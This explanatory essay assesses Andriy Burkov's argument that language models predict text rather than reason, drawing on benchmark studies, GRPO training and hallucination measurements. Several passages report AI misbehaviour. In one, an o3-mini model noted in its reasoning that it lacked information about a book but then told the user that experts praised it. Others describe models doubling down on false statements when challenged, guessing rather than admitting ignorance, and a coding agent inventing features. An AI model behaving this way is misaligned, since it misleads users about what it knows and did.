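# Andriy Burkov's argument that language models predict text and do not reason

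## Who Burkov is and what next-token prediction means

Andriy Burkov is a machine-learning practitioner and textbook author who lives in Quebec City. He is also a widely read critic of what technology companies say about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These networks learn from large amounts of text and produce their output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Burkov argues that these models produce text that resembles their training data, and that people mistake it for thought. People usually shorten this view to the claim that the models only do "next-token prediction". That phrase has an exact meaning, which settles less about whether the models reason than it seems to.

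Burkov studied computer engineering in Sevastopol and took his doctorate at Université Laval in Quebec around 2010. His subject was multi-agent systems, in which several programs act in a shared environment and each chooses its own actions. He judges the products that companies now sell as "AI agents" by what the word meant in his field. After two years at Fujitsu, he joined a small Quebec City firm that collected job advertisements from the web. CEB bought the firm, Gartner bought CEB, and Gartner later sold the business off as TalentNeuron. Burkov told Jon Krohn on the Super Data Science Podcast's *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025) that he worked for four companies "without changing my chair". As machine learning lead, he ran a team of four that extracted skills, salaries and job titles from the advertisements.

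Most people know Burkov through his books. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence, wrote of *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* (2019) that Burkov had taken on "a very useful but impossibly hard task". Burkov then wrote a book on machine-learning engineering, followed by *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book* (2025), which takes readers who know some Python from word counts to a working language model. In March 2025, his LinkedIn newsletter on artificial intelligence had nearly 900,000 subscribers.

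He left TalentNeuron that same month. Stackforce's *Andriy Burkov*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile from early 2026, lists him as the founder of ChapterPal, which he started in June 2025, and as an adviser to the software company MindsDB. He lists ten roles at ChapterPal, from CEO to web designer, and his skills there include "vibe-coding" (having a model write software from a description) and "chatting with chatbots". In *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, a Pondering AI interview from later in 2025, he described building an application for professional translators in a weekend, including billing and log-in. So he uses language models heavily, but he objects to claims about what they are and what they will soon replace.

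### From counting words to neural networks

In the March 2025 interview, Burkov explained language models by starting with an old kind that only counts words. Such a model finds every occurrence of "she rides a" in a large collection of text and counts the words that come next. If "horse" follows 100 times, "car" follows 70 times and nothing else follows, the model gives "horse" a probability of 100/170, or 59%, and "car" 41%. To write text, as Burkov describes it, the program adds the word with the highest count to the sentence and then looks up the next one. Phone keyboards still suggest words in roughly this way. Chatbots often draw at random from the probabilities instead, which in this example would produce "car" in about two sentences out of five.

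Burkov's book includes a working next-token predictor. The program counts word sequences in the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English from 1961, and completes "she was riding a" with "horse". It picks the word by looking up those counts in a table, so nobody would say it knows anything about riding.

The table also limits it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000 to the fifth power, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of five words. Burkov says that Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Even that much text can contain at most about one in 17 billion of those sequences. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary English that nobody happened to write down. Five words is also a very short context, since users now routinely paste in thousands.

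If "language models" appears 200 times in the collection and "sing" never follows it, the program gives "sing" a probability of zero, even though "language models sing" is good English. The usual fix, called backoff, drops the earliest word and looks up the shorter sequence. Burkov illustrates the drawback with a sentence that begins "according to WHO, COVID-19 is a". If the collection is older than the disease, the program drops all the useful words and ends up predicting from "is a" alone.

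A neural network predicts the next token without the table. It turns each token into a list of numbers, combines the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the correct token would have received a slightly higher probability. Tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists, so the network can give a sensible probability to a sentence that isn't in its training data.

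A measure called perplexity shows how much this helps. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick among 10 equally likely ones. Burkov's counting program scores 299 on text he held back from it. He puts GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at about 20 and modern large models below 5. The comparison is rough because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits words into tokens, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain.

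The networks generalise beyond the sequences in their training data, and could not work otherwise. The dispute is about how far they generalise and by what means.

### What the formula leaves open

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of a text. At each position t, a next-token predictor supplies

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the probability of each possible token xₜ given all the tokens before it. The probabilities over the whole vocabulary add up to 1. In a toy example from the book with a vocabulary of five words, the text so far is "language models are", and the model gives "cool" a probability of 0.77 and "useless" 0.05.

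Multiplying such terms together gives the probability of a complete text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of "she rides a horse" is the probability that a text opens with "she", times the probability that "rides" comes next, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for every probability distribution over texts, whatever produced the texts, as long as a marker for the end of the text counts as a token.

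The formula alone doesn't show that language models do not reason, because it also fits people and programs that work in other ways. When a person types an email, each possible next word has some probability given the words so far. The formula also fits a chess program that prints its moves after searching millions of positions. Given the text "17 × 23 =", a good predictor puts nearly all its probability on 391. It might do so because that line was in its training data or because something inside it multiplies, and nobody could tell which from this one output.

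The essay *Neural Language Models* distinguishes what a model computes from how it computes it, using a scheme that goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr. Any such language model computes the probability of the next token given the current ones. The formula specifies only what is computed, and a lookup table, a neural network or a brain-like computer could each compute it in a different way.

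The form of the output does not restrict the task much either. One exercise in Burkov's book is to train GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that is tiny by current standards, further so that it writes one of six emotion words after a short message such as "I feel very happy". This turns a classification problem into next-word prediction. The model gets 94% of unseen messages right, compared with 89% for a conventional classifier based on which words and word pairs occur.

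None of this is evidence that language models reason, since a large enough lookup table would satisfy the formula as well as a calculator does. But a critic who argues that a model does not think because it predicts the next token also needs the premise that training leaves the network with something more like a store of remembered phrasings than a set of general methods. Burkov offers a premise of this sort when he argues that models are reliable only on problems similar to their training data, and tests can support or undermine that claim.

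### From predictor to problem solver

"Next-token prediction" has a second sense, which concerns how developers train a model rather than the form of its output. Burkov described the training stages in the March 2025 interview, while explaining why the Chinese company DeepSeek had become a threat to its American rivals. After pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model cannot hold a conversation. At that point, he said, "it's just the next word predictor". (The transcript misprints "pretrain" as "retrain", which obscures that he means this stage.) The developer must then turn the model into a chatbot that answers questions, and after that into a problem solver that can work with a user over several exchanges on something like a piece of code.

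In that passage, therefore, Burkov applied the word "just" to an unfinished model, one that had not yet been turned into a product like ChatGPT. People commonly use the phrase about ChatGPT itself.

In his book, Burkov shows how large the difference is by asking two versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to continue the list "apple, orange, tomato". The version with only pre-training produces a remark about healthy fruit and vegetables, then repeats one sentence about fibre and vitamins over and over. The other version has the same number of parameters but has also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of good answers. It adds banana, grapefruit, strawberry, pineapple and blueberry.

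Burkov points out that fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on well-chosen conversations instead of general web text. In the emotion exercise, the training procedure also ignores errors on the words of the question and corrects the model only on the answer. He adds that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" knowledge and skills that the model picked up in pre-training but had no occasion to display. This fits a little awkwardly with the description "just the next word predictor", because it implies that the model gained those skills by learning to predict text.

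For the problem-solving stage, companies used to pay experts to write example solutions. DeepSeek relied instead on reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The trained model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the formula still fits. But the training has made answers that pass the check more likely, so the probabilities no longer estimate what would come next in any existing body of text. Burkov was right about the form of the output when he said on Pondering AI that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, still depend on "token-by-token prediction". In March he had made a different claim, about pre-training, in nearly the same words.

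### Four claims that run together

Burkov's statements, like most of this debate, mix four claims: that language models only predict likely text, that they do not understand it, that they do not reason, and that they have no world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they change. None of these claims follows from another without an extra premise. For example, a weather forecast is only a prediction, but the computer that makes it runs a detailed model of the atmosphere.

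Burkov made the claim about prediction outright on Pondering AI, saying of language models, "This is what they do. They repeat text." He was describing a user who declares a model to be an agent, asks it to restate its goal, and takes the fluent paraphrase as a sign that it has one. The statement is too strong as a general description, since a program that could only repeat text could not have helped with his translation application. Earlier in the conversation he said more carefully that models "are limited to the data set on which they were trained", and compared them to an image classifier that always gets an animal wrong because its training set had no pictures of it.

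Burkov said on the Super Data Science Podcast that a language model "doesn't really understand what it does, it just generates text", while arguing that calling a model an agent does not give it goals. But in the same interview he said that BERT and RoBERTa, earlier models from Google and Facebook that classify text and cannot hold a conversation, "understood text very well". He had also built a chatbot for TalentNeuron that fills in its answers from a database and fixed templates, so that a model cannot invent figures. He described the language model's role in it as "to understand, but not to inform". The preface to his book also describes machines learning to understand the world through language.

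Engineers say that a system understands a sentence when it gets the right information out of it. Burkov is evidently denying something more, which seems to include a sense of what one is doing and of where one's knowledge runs out, so it would be unfair to call his position contradictory. But he does not define this kind of understanding in either interview, and without a definition it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong or settle the argument.

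Burkov does not say outright in either conversation that models do not reason. In March he says that they cannot plan: "They don't have the ability to actually plan. They are reactive." He contrasts them with humans, who make provision for people not yet born. Planning of that kind is at most a part of reasoning, and a system with no projects of its own could still work through a proof. He comes close to denying that models reason on Pondering AI, where he recalls that when ChatGPT first came out "we were under an impression that it really thinks", and says that people now know better. In an earlier post, from August 2024, he claimed that the models merely match patterns.

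Burkov does not mention world models in either interview. He comes closest in a story about a tractor manufacturer that sends an AI agent to find a replacement part. He predicts that the agent will return with a BMW part because the model "has no idea about tractors", which he attributes to the web having little detail about the insides of tractors. More data might fix that problem. The claim that language models have no world model is stronger. It means that even a network trained on a library of tractor manuals would represent only sentences about tractors, and nothing of how the parts fit together.

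## The 2024 claim that language models only match patterns

Burkov's first impression of ChatGPT, that it "really thinks", did not last, though he doesn't mention a particular moment or paper that changed his mind. He told Pondering AI that people had expected answers "no one else could think of". He was disappointed when he tried to use language models to write his book about them, which he started about a year before the interview. They constantly produced false statements, and if he objected, the model would agree and offer a new version, which could also be false. He kept using them for proofreading, copy editing and translation.

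In a post on X on 18 August 2024, Burkov complained that people were "back to discussing LLMs' ability to reason" and asked whether they had spent the past two years in a bunker. He wrote that anyone who had worked with the models would know that "they're obviously pattern-matching machines".

He then proposed a test that begins with asking a model to write something incorrect. Thought Eddies, a software developer's log that quoted the post the same day, includes only this opening. Burkov probably reasoned that training text contains far more correct solutions than deliberately wrong ones, so a system that reproduces familiar solutions will tend to write a correct one even when asked for an error. A person who understands a solution can easily put an error in it on purpose. If that is the test, a model might fail it only because developers also train chatbots to be accurate and helpful.

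Burkov appealed to experience in the post and described the failures he expects more fully in the 2025 interview. He would bet against a model writing a good driver for unusual hardware, because people rarely put such low-level code online. He also imagined a scientist who is the first to work on certain molecules and wants a program to find them in documents. He said the scientist would have to spell out the method line by line in English, and might as well write it in Python. He didn't report trying either task.

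The developer behind Thought Eddies replied that a huge amount of the world's work is pattern matching, such as converting data from one format to another or working out what an error light on a thermostat means. A model can therefore be useful even if it only matches patterns. Burkov would probably agree, since he built an application with one in a weekend. The developer also conceded that a model probably could not have invented one of the developer's own programs without a very specific description, which is close to Burkov's point about the molecules.

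Another part of the reply is harder for Burkov to accommodate. The developer learns by watching more skilled people solve problems, and wasn't sure when pattern matching becomes different from reasoning. One way to tell them apart is to change the details of a problem but keep the rules for solving it. A solver who applies general rules should do about as well as before, while one who relies on resemblance to old examples should do worse. A fall in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model tested doesn't reliably follow the rules. It doesn't show that the model has no grasp of them, since people who understand long division also get it wrong, and it doesn't show what other models can do.

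### School maths with new names and numbers

Researchers at Apple published the best-known test of this kind in October 2024, so Burkov can't have relied on it in his August post. He doesn't mention it on Pondering AI either.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) based *GSM-Symbolic* on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that developers often use to compare models. Because the problems are public, they may appear in a model's training data. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 new problems from each template and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000.

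In one problem, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs $6 plus $25, or $31. The researchers also wrote harder versions with extra conditions. In the hardest, the price falls again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, and the caller gets 25% off any bill above $10. The same call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount.

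Accuracy stayed close to the original score when only the names were changed, and fell further when the numbers were changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. o1-preview and o1-mini were OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the last two listed are small models from Google and Microsoft.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant clause |
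|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The second column of figures supports this only weakly. The researchers wrote that all models do worse on the new problems, but in their own results o1-mini does slightly better and GPT-4o hardly changes. Gemma2-9b-it loses eight points but still solves 79% of the problems, which it could not do by recalling answers, since it is unlikely to have seen the exact numbers before. A model that had memorised some of the original problems, and solved the rest by a sound but imperfect method, would show the same fall.

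The researchers also considered it important that accuracy varied across the 50 sets of problems. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. They thought a schoolchild who understood the maths wouldn't vary like this. But a child with a 79% chance of getting each problem right would vary at least as much through luck. On sets of 100 problems, the child's scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the researchers measured about 3 for Gemma2-9b.

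The researchers also treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores, although one different answer out of 100 would move it by a full point. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected to this in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations* and noted that nearly all the open models in the study were small. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

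*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the comparison on 20 of the open models with a method that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Allowing for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

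For five of the eight models, the effect also stopped being significant when the researchers either reworded the worked examples in the prompt or asked for the solution as a short program. This is a problem for Apple's explanation, because the problems were as new as before. But it doesn't show that the models follow rules reliably, since rewording the examples shouldn't much affect a system that does.

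### Small kiwis and last year's prices

The last column of the table is much stronger evidence. GPT-4o's score fell by about 32 points, which is too much to be noise, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this part of the study.

Here the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

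In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19. The problem asks what he should pay now and adds that prices were 10% cheaper last year, which doesn't affect the correct total of $291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models tend to turn phrases into arithmetic operations without understanding them, so that a "discount" becomes a multiplication whatever the context. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail generally didn't help, although a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

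But some of the clauses aren't clearly irrelevant. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer intends to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, the difference in what the buyer paid. o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. The "if" makes the donation part of the question, and a careful reader could easily suppose it mattered.

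*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 rerun that tested how much this matters. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, which gave 945 usable problems. On the full set, the models lost about as much accuracy as in the original study. The team then used GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 problems passed. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which the team could not distinguish from zero.

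The team tested Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple ran its study. Because GPT-4o had not changed, the difference in results must come from the problems, not from improvements in models since 2024.

One clause that passed the check offers 15% off for buying 50 or more anchors, but the customer in the problem buys fewer. A model that turned every discount into a multiplication would get this wrong. These three models made almost no errors on problems like this, so Apple's description doesn't seem to fit them.

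The rerun is also limited because the surviving set is small and a language model chose it, so it may favour clauses that language models find easy to dismiss. When Claude Opus sorted the clauses, it disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many of them, and the two kept very different shares, 12% and 36%, but neither selection produced a detectable fall in accuracy. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every error in the original study. The team thinks a model can reasonably act on a remark about unusually small fruit, because nobody would otherwise have mentioned it. That may explain why a model subtracts five kiwis, but the answer is still wrong. o1-preview also made an error when it used last year's prices in Liam's problem, which is about current prices.

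### The Tower of Hanoi

By mid-2025, critics had begun to target reasoning models, which produce intermediate text called a chain of thought. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, tested these models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. On Pondering AI, Burkov does not mention this study either.

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with discs stacked on the first from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 7 for three discs, 127 for seven and 255 for eight. The rules and the method stay the same as the stack grows. To move eight discs, the player moves the top seven to the second peg, moves the largest to the third,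 then moves the seven on top of it.

The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Burkov could name only two other scientists who publicly criticized the industry's claims. One of them, Gary Marcus, noted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight.

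Shojaee and colleagues reported two further results that seem to favour the pattern-matching view. Near the point of failure, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. Models also still failed when given the explicit algorithm.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the main rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. It pointed out a plain mistake in another of the puzzles, which involves getting pairs of people across a river in a boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models as failing when they didn't solve it.

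Lawsen objects that the models in the Hanoi test ran out of space or stopped early to avoid running out. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs. Listing the moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits that most models failed well before the limit, but argues that they cut their answers short by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

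Claude's results give this some support. If the model made random errors at a constant rate, 80% success over 127 moves would imply about 64% over 255 moves. Its success rate instead fell to almost zero, which suggests that it did something different at eight discs. It may have given up early, but it may also have lost track of a method it could follow only so far.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The models could therefore state the general method, but they may not have worked it out themselves, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and its solution is widely available online.

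Neither experiment separates reasoning from pattern matching as clearly as its paper's title suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a program with the correct rule but could not reliably apply that rule itself for 255 moves. That limited what a user could trust it to do in early 2025. Most people would also lose their place during 255 moves, and few would conclude that they had never understood the puzzle.

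## How reasoning models changed the argument in 2025

Burkov's argument became more specific in 2025, largely because of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released that January. On the Super Data Science Podcast, he called it probably the most important thing to happen to language models since ChatGPT, mainly because of its low cost. By his estimates, DeepSeek had cut the cost of training a leading model from $20–50 million to $5–10 million, and it charged $2 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60. DeepSeek had also published its method, so anyone could copy it.

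The training method matters more than the price in judging whether models reason. Burkov conceded that reinforcement learning had made models much better at maths and logic. He kept his general view of language models, but in 2025 he mostly discussed where they fail and why. Those claims are easier to check than the claim that models are "obviously pattern-matching machines".

### Rewarding correct answers

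Burkov's examples of problems that a program can check include a maths problem with the answer 42 and a detective puzzle in which the killer is the cook. For programming, a developer can remove a section from a public code repository and ask the model to write the missing section. The reward is 1 if the answer matches or the repository compiles, and 0 otherwise. He said that DeepSeek built close to a million such tasks automatically. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, explains that developers had relied on human judgement before because it is hard to specify a reward for everything a chatbot does, and easier to ask people which of two responses they prefer.

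Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that turns these rewards into training. As Tunix's *GRPO Demo* describes it, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the rest of the group:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer scores 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If seven of the eight had been correct, each would have scored only +0.38 and the single wrong answer −2.65, so an answer has more influence when its outcome is rarer.

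If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO can therefore strengthen only solutions that the model already finds occasionally, though practice on easier problems may bring harder ones within reach. A bigger problem is that the reward ignores how the model got its answer. In a puzzle with five suspects, a model that picks one at random will be right a fifth of the time and earn full marks. Over many puzzles, a sound method earns more than guessing, but so might a shortcut that happens to work on this kind of puzzle.

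Burkov wrote a version of the algorithm from scratch and published it as a tutorial, which BestHub summarises. His code trains the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, on GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems that Apple's researchers had rewritten with new names and numbers. He reports about 90% accuracy after training. That is impressive for such a small model, but the test problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the result doesn't show how well the model solves other kinds of problems.

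*No Supervision, No Problem*, a bachelor's project by Steringa, also applied GRPO to small Qwen models using GSM8K. Models already specialised in maths improved a lot, while general-purpose ones improved modestly. This suggests that the gain depends heavily on what a model learned beforehand, which fits Burkov's view that later training mostly "unlocks" existing skills.

### Potatoes and tomatoes

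On Pondering AI, Burkov explained why writing a chain of thought helps a model. His example is a model summarising a document about potatoes. It generates one word at a time, before the rest of the summary has been determined. At some point "potato" is likely because of the document, but "tomato" is about as likely because of the words already written. The program draws at random and gets "tomato", and from then on the model has to continue a text about tomatoes.

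A reasoning model first fills what Burkov calls a buffer with different facts and different versions of the summary. It can then condition the final text on both the buffer and the document, which should give "potato" much more support.

Extra drafts in the buffer would help only if they were better than chance, or if there were some way to check them against the document. If each draft had an even chance of containing "tomato", a majority of five drafts would be wrong half the time. If each draft were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 68% of the time.

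The buffer can also hold intermediate results. To multiply 17 by 23, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, and add them to get 391. People use scratch paper for the same purpose. Burkov's account reasonably explains why the extra text helps, but it does not rule out that the model is reasoning.

Burkov also noticed that reasoning models often "double down on lies" when he objects and generate more false statements to support them, whereas older models gave way.

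### Problems unlike the training data

Burkov's main objection in 2025 was that a model becomes unreliable when a problem differs too much from its training data. His examples include the hardware driver, the tractor part and plasma control. He expects an agent to do well at compiling a news digest, and perhaps at booking a hotel, because the web is full of news pages and the code of reservation systems. But he expects agents to "break their teeth" on a company's internal network, where they encounter old payroll software and outdated documents for the first time.

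Users can't tell in advance which kind of problem they have, because developers keep their training data secret. Burkov says everyone knows what a hammer can do, but with AI "you have no way to know". Testing is of limited help, because people test a system on inputs they thought of themselves, and customers send it different ones. When the system fails, the company doesn't know whether a few extra training examples would fix the problem or whether no number would be enough.

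The same secrecy makes Burkov's explanation hard to test. He can attribute any success to similar examples in the training data and any failure to their absence, and nobody outside the company can check. His claims are easier to test when he makes a prediction beforehand, as he did with his "99.99999% guarantee" that the agent would buy a part for a BMW or a Mercedes. A sensible buyer, though, would give the agent the tractor's parts catalogue, and Burkov accepts that supplying documents helps a great deal. He guessed that it might cut false answers from 20% or 30% to 1% or 2%.

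His work at TalentNeuron also shows that his argument depends on what counts as "similar". His team used to label examples by hand in each of about 25 languages to train programs that find the salary in a job advertisement. By 2025 they could add a new language by training on the labelled examples from the others, because in any language "it's still a salary". The model's pre-training had presumably included text in the new language, but the model had not been trained on this task in that language. Burkov said that models had become very good at generalising across languages. If this counts as in distribution, the term covers a good deal more than resemblance to particular documents.

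### Knowing what it doesn't know

Burkov also says that language models can't tell when a question goes beyond their knowledge. A person who knows little astronomy will send a serious question to a specialist, but a model "will still answer you".

He tested this shortly before the March interview by asking o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, whether his new book was good. (The transcript gives the title of his first book, presumably by mistake.) The book had just come out, so the model should have had no information about it. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that this seemed to be a new book and that it had little information about it, then discussed his earlier book and his reputation. It then answered that experts and readers praised the new book, without indicating that this was speculation.

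The chain of thought had correctly identified the gap, but the model's answer to the user left it out. This is a serious fault, though not quite the one Burkov describes. Another of his tests also suggests that a model can have information and not give it to the user. A chatbot said it had never heard of Andriy Burkov, but when he asked who wrote *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, it named him. Burkov thinks the developer had trained the model to say it didn't know obscure names, which he called a hack.

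There are now better measurements. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers, while 4% means one or two.

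Carbon achieves its low rate without refusing almost everything. Its net score is 54. If that is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declines the rest or answers them only in part. When it commits to an answer, it is right more than nine times in ten, so it must have some way of separating the questions it can answer from those it can't.

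Burkov was wrong if he meant that no language model can do this. His warning still applies to Astra, which has the second-highest accuracy on the same test but guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer.

Rewards may explain part of the difference. In Burkov's description of R1, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Admitting ignorance therefore earns nothing, and a guess with a one in ten chance of being right has a higher expected reward. If a wrong answer earned -1 and a refusal earned 0, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Applying this explanation to Google's and OpenAI's models is speculation, but a habit of guessing doesn't have to come from next-token prediction.

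### Why he thought agents "won't fly"

Before the March interview, Burkov wrote to Krohn that AI agents "won't fly", meaning that they wouldn't work except in a few narrow uses such as collecting information from the web.

Some of Burkov's reasons concern engineering. A programmer normally finds a fault by pausing the program and stepping through it. If 25 agents run independently, the others keep running while the programmer examines one, and nobody can usefully step through the neural network inside each agent. Debugging would be hard even if every agent reasoned well. Organisations of people are hard to debug too, and Burkov pointed out that they compensate with safeguards such as requiring two people to turn two keys at once. He thinks agents must become about as reliable as people before anyone can build such systems from them.

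Burkov also complains that the agents aren't agents. He takes the term from Russell and Norvig's textbook, where, in his paraphrase, an agent acts in an environment, receives feedback and uses it to choose the best next action. Companies, he says, just tell an ordinary language model that it is an agent. This criticism is fair when the product is only a prompt, but less fair when the model was trained the way R1 was, by writing code and getting a result from the compiler. Each episode is short and gives only one piece of feedback, but that feedback does train the model to choose actions that succeed.

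Burkov also objects that a model's agency "came from you", the person who gave it instructions. But under his textbook definition, a chess program counts as an agent even though its goal comes from a programmer. On planning, he rates models below even chimpanzees, some of which will keep a stick overnight because they expect to need it to get a banana the next day. But models can plan within a single task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

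### How errors add up

Burkov's simpler argument against long chains of automated decisions is that errors accumulate. If a system makes the wrong choice 15% of the time at each step, its chance of finishing without an error tends to zero very fast, as he roughly put it. The chance is 0.85³, or 61%, after three steps and 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, after ten.

Burkov was talking about a program that finds job advertisements on company websites, not about agents in general. Such a program might need 15 separate decisions, each made by a language model. If each decision is 85% accurate, the chance of getting all 15 right is 9%. At 95% accuracy it is 46%, and at 99% it is 86%. He advised building the prototype with language models and then replacing the weakest ones with classifiers trained for the job, which makes good sense given these figures.

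The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages breaks the second assumption. Suppose it notices four out of five of its mistakes, never raises a false alarm, and tries once more with the same 85% chance of success. Each step then succeeds about 95% of the time, and ten steps succeed about 61% of the time instead of 20%. But an unnoticed mistake can make every later step worse.

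Burkov has cited Devin, a coding agent, as evidence that agents don't work, and put its success rate at 25%. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, had advertised it as able to carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". The company Answer.AI tried it for a month and reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) that it succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks, failed at 14 and produced inconclusive results on 3. That is a 15% success rate, so Burkov's figure was too high.

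Several of the failures look like the ones he predicts. Devin couldn't work with nbdev, a specialised programming tool that Answer.AI relies on, even though the team gave it extensive documentation. It also spent more than a day attempting something that a web-hosting service doesn't support, and invented features in the process. But it got stuck collecting a researcher's latest papers from Google Scholar too, and Burkov considers gathering information from the web the most promising use. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, so a task's familiarity alone was a weak predictor.

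The same developers avoided most of these problems with Cursor, an editor in which a language model helps but a person directs each step. This suggests that much of the trouble came from uncorrected errors. The result also applies to Devin as it was in January 2025. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes a plan to build the new model into Devin on launch day.

### "Anything that wasn't in the training data"

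Burkov also stated his main objection more strongly in 2025, saying that a model "cannot do anything that wasn't in the training data". His own account of R1 makes this claim hard to defend. GRPO reinforces any solution the model generates that reaches the right answer, even if no person has ever written down a similar one.

Burkov could reply, correctly, that the practice problems are training data too, and that GRPO works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. But "training data" then includes solutions the model itself generated during training, and the claim means only that a model's abilities come from its training, which doesn't help predict which new problems it will solve.

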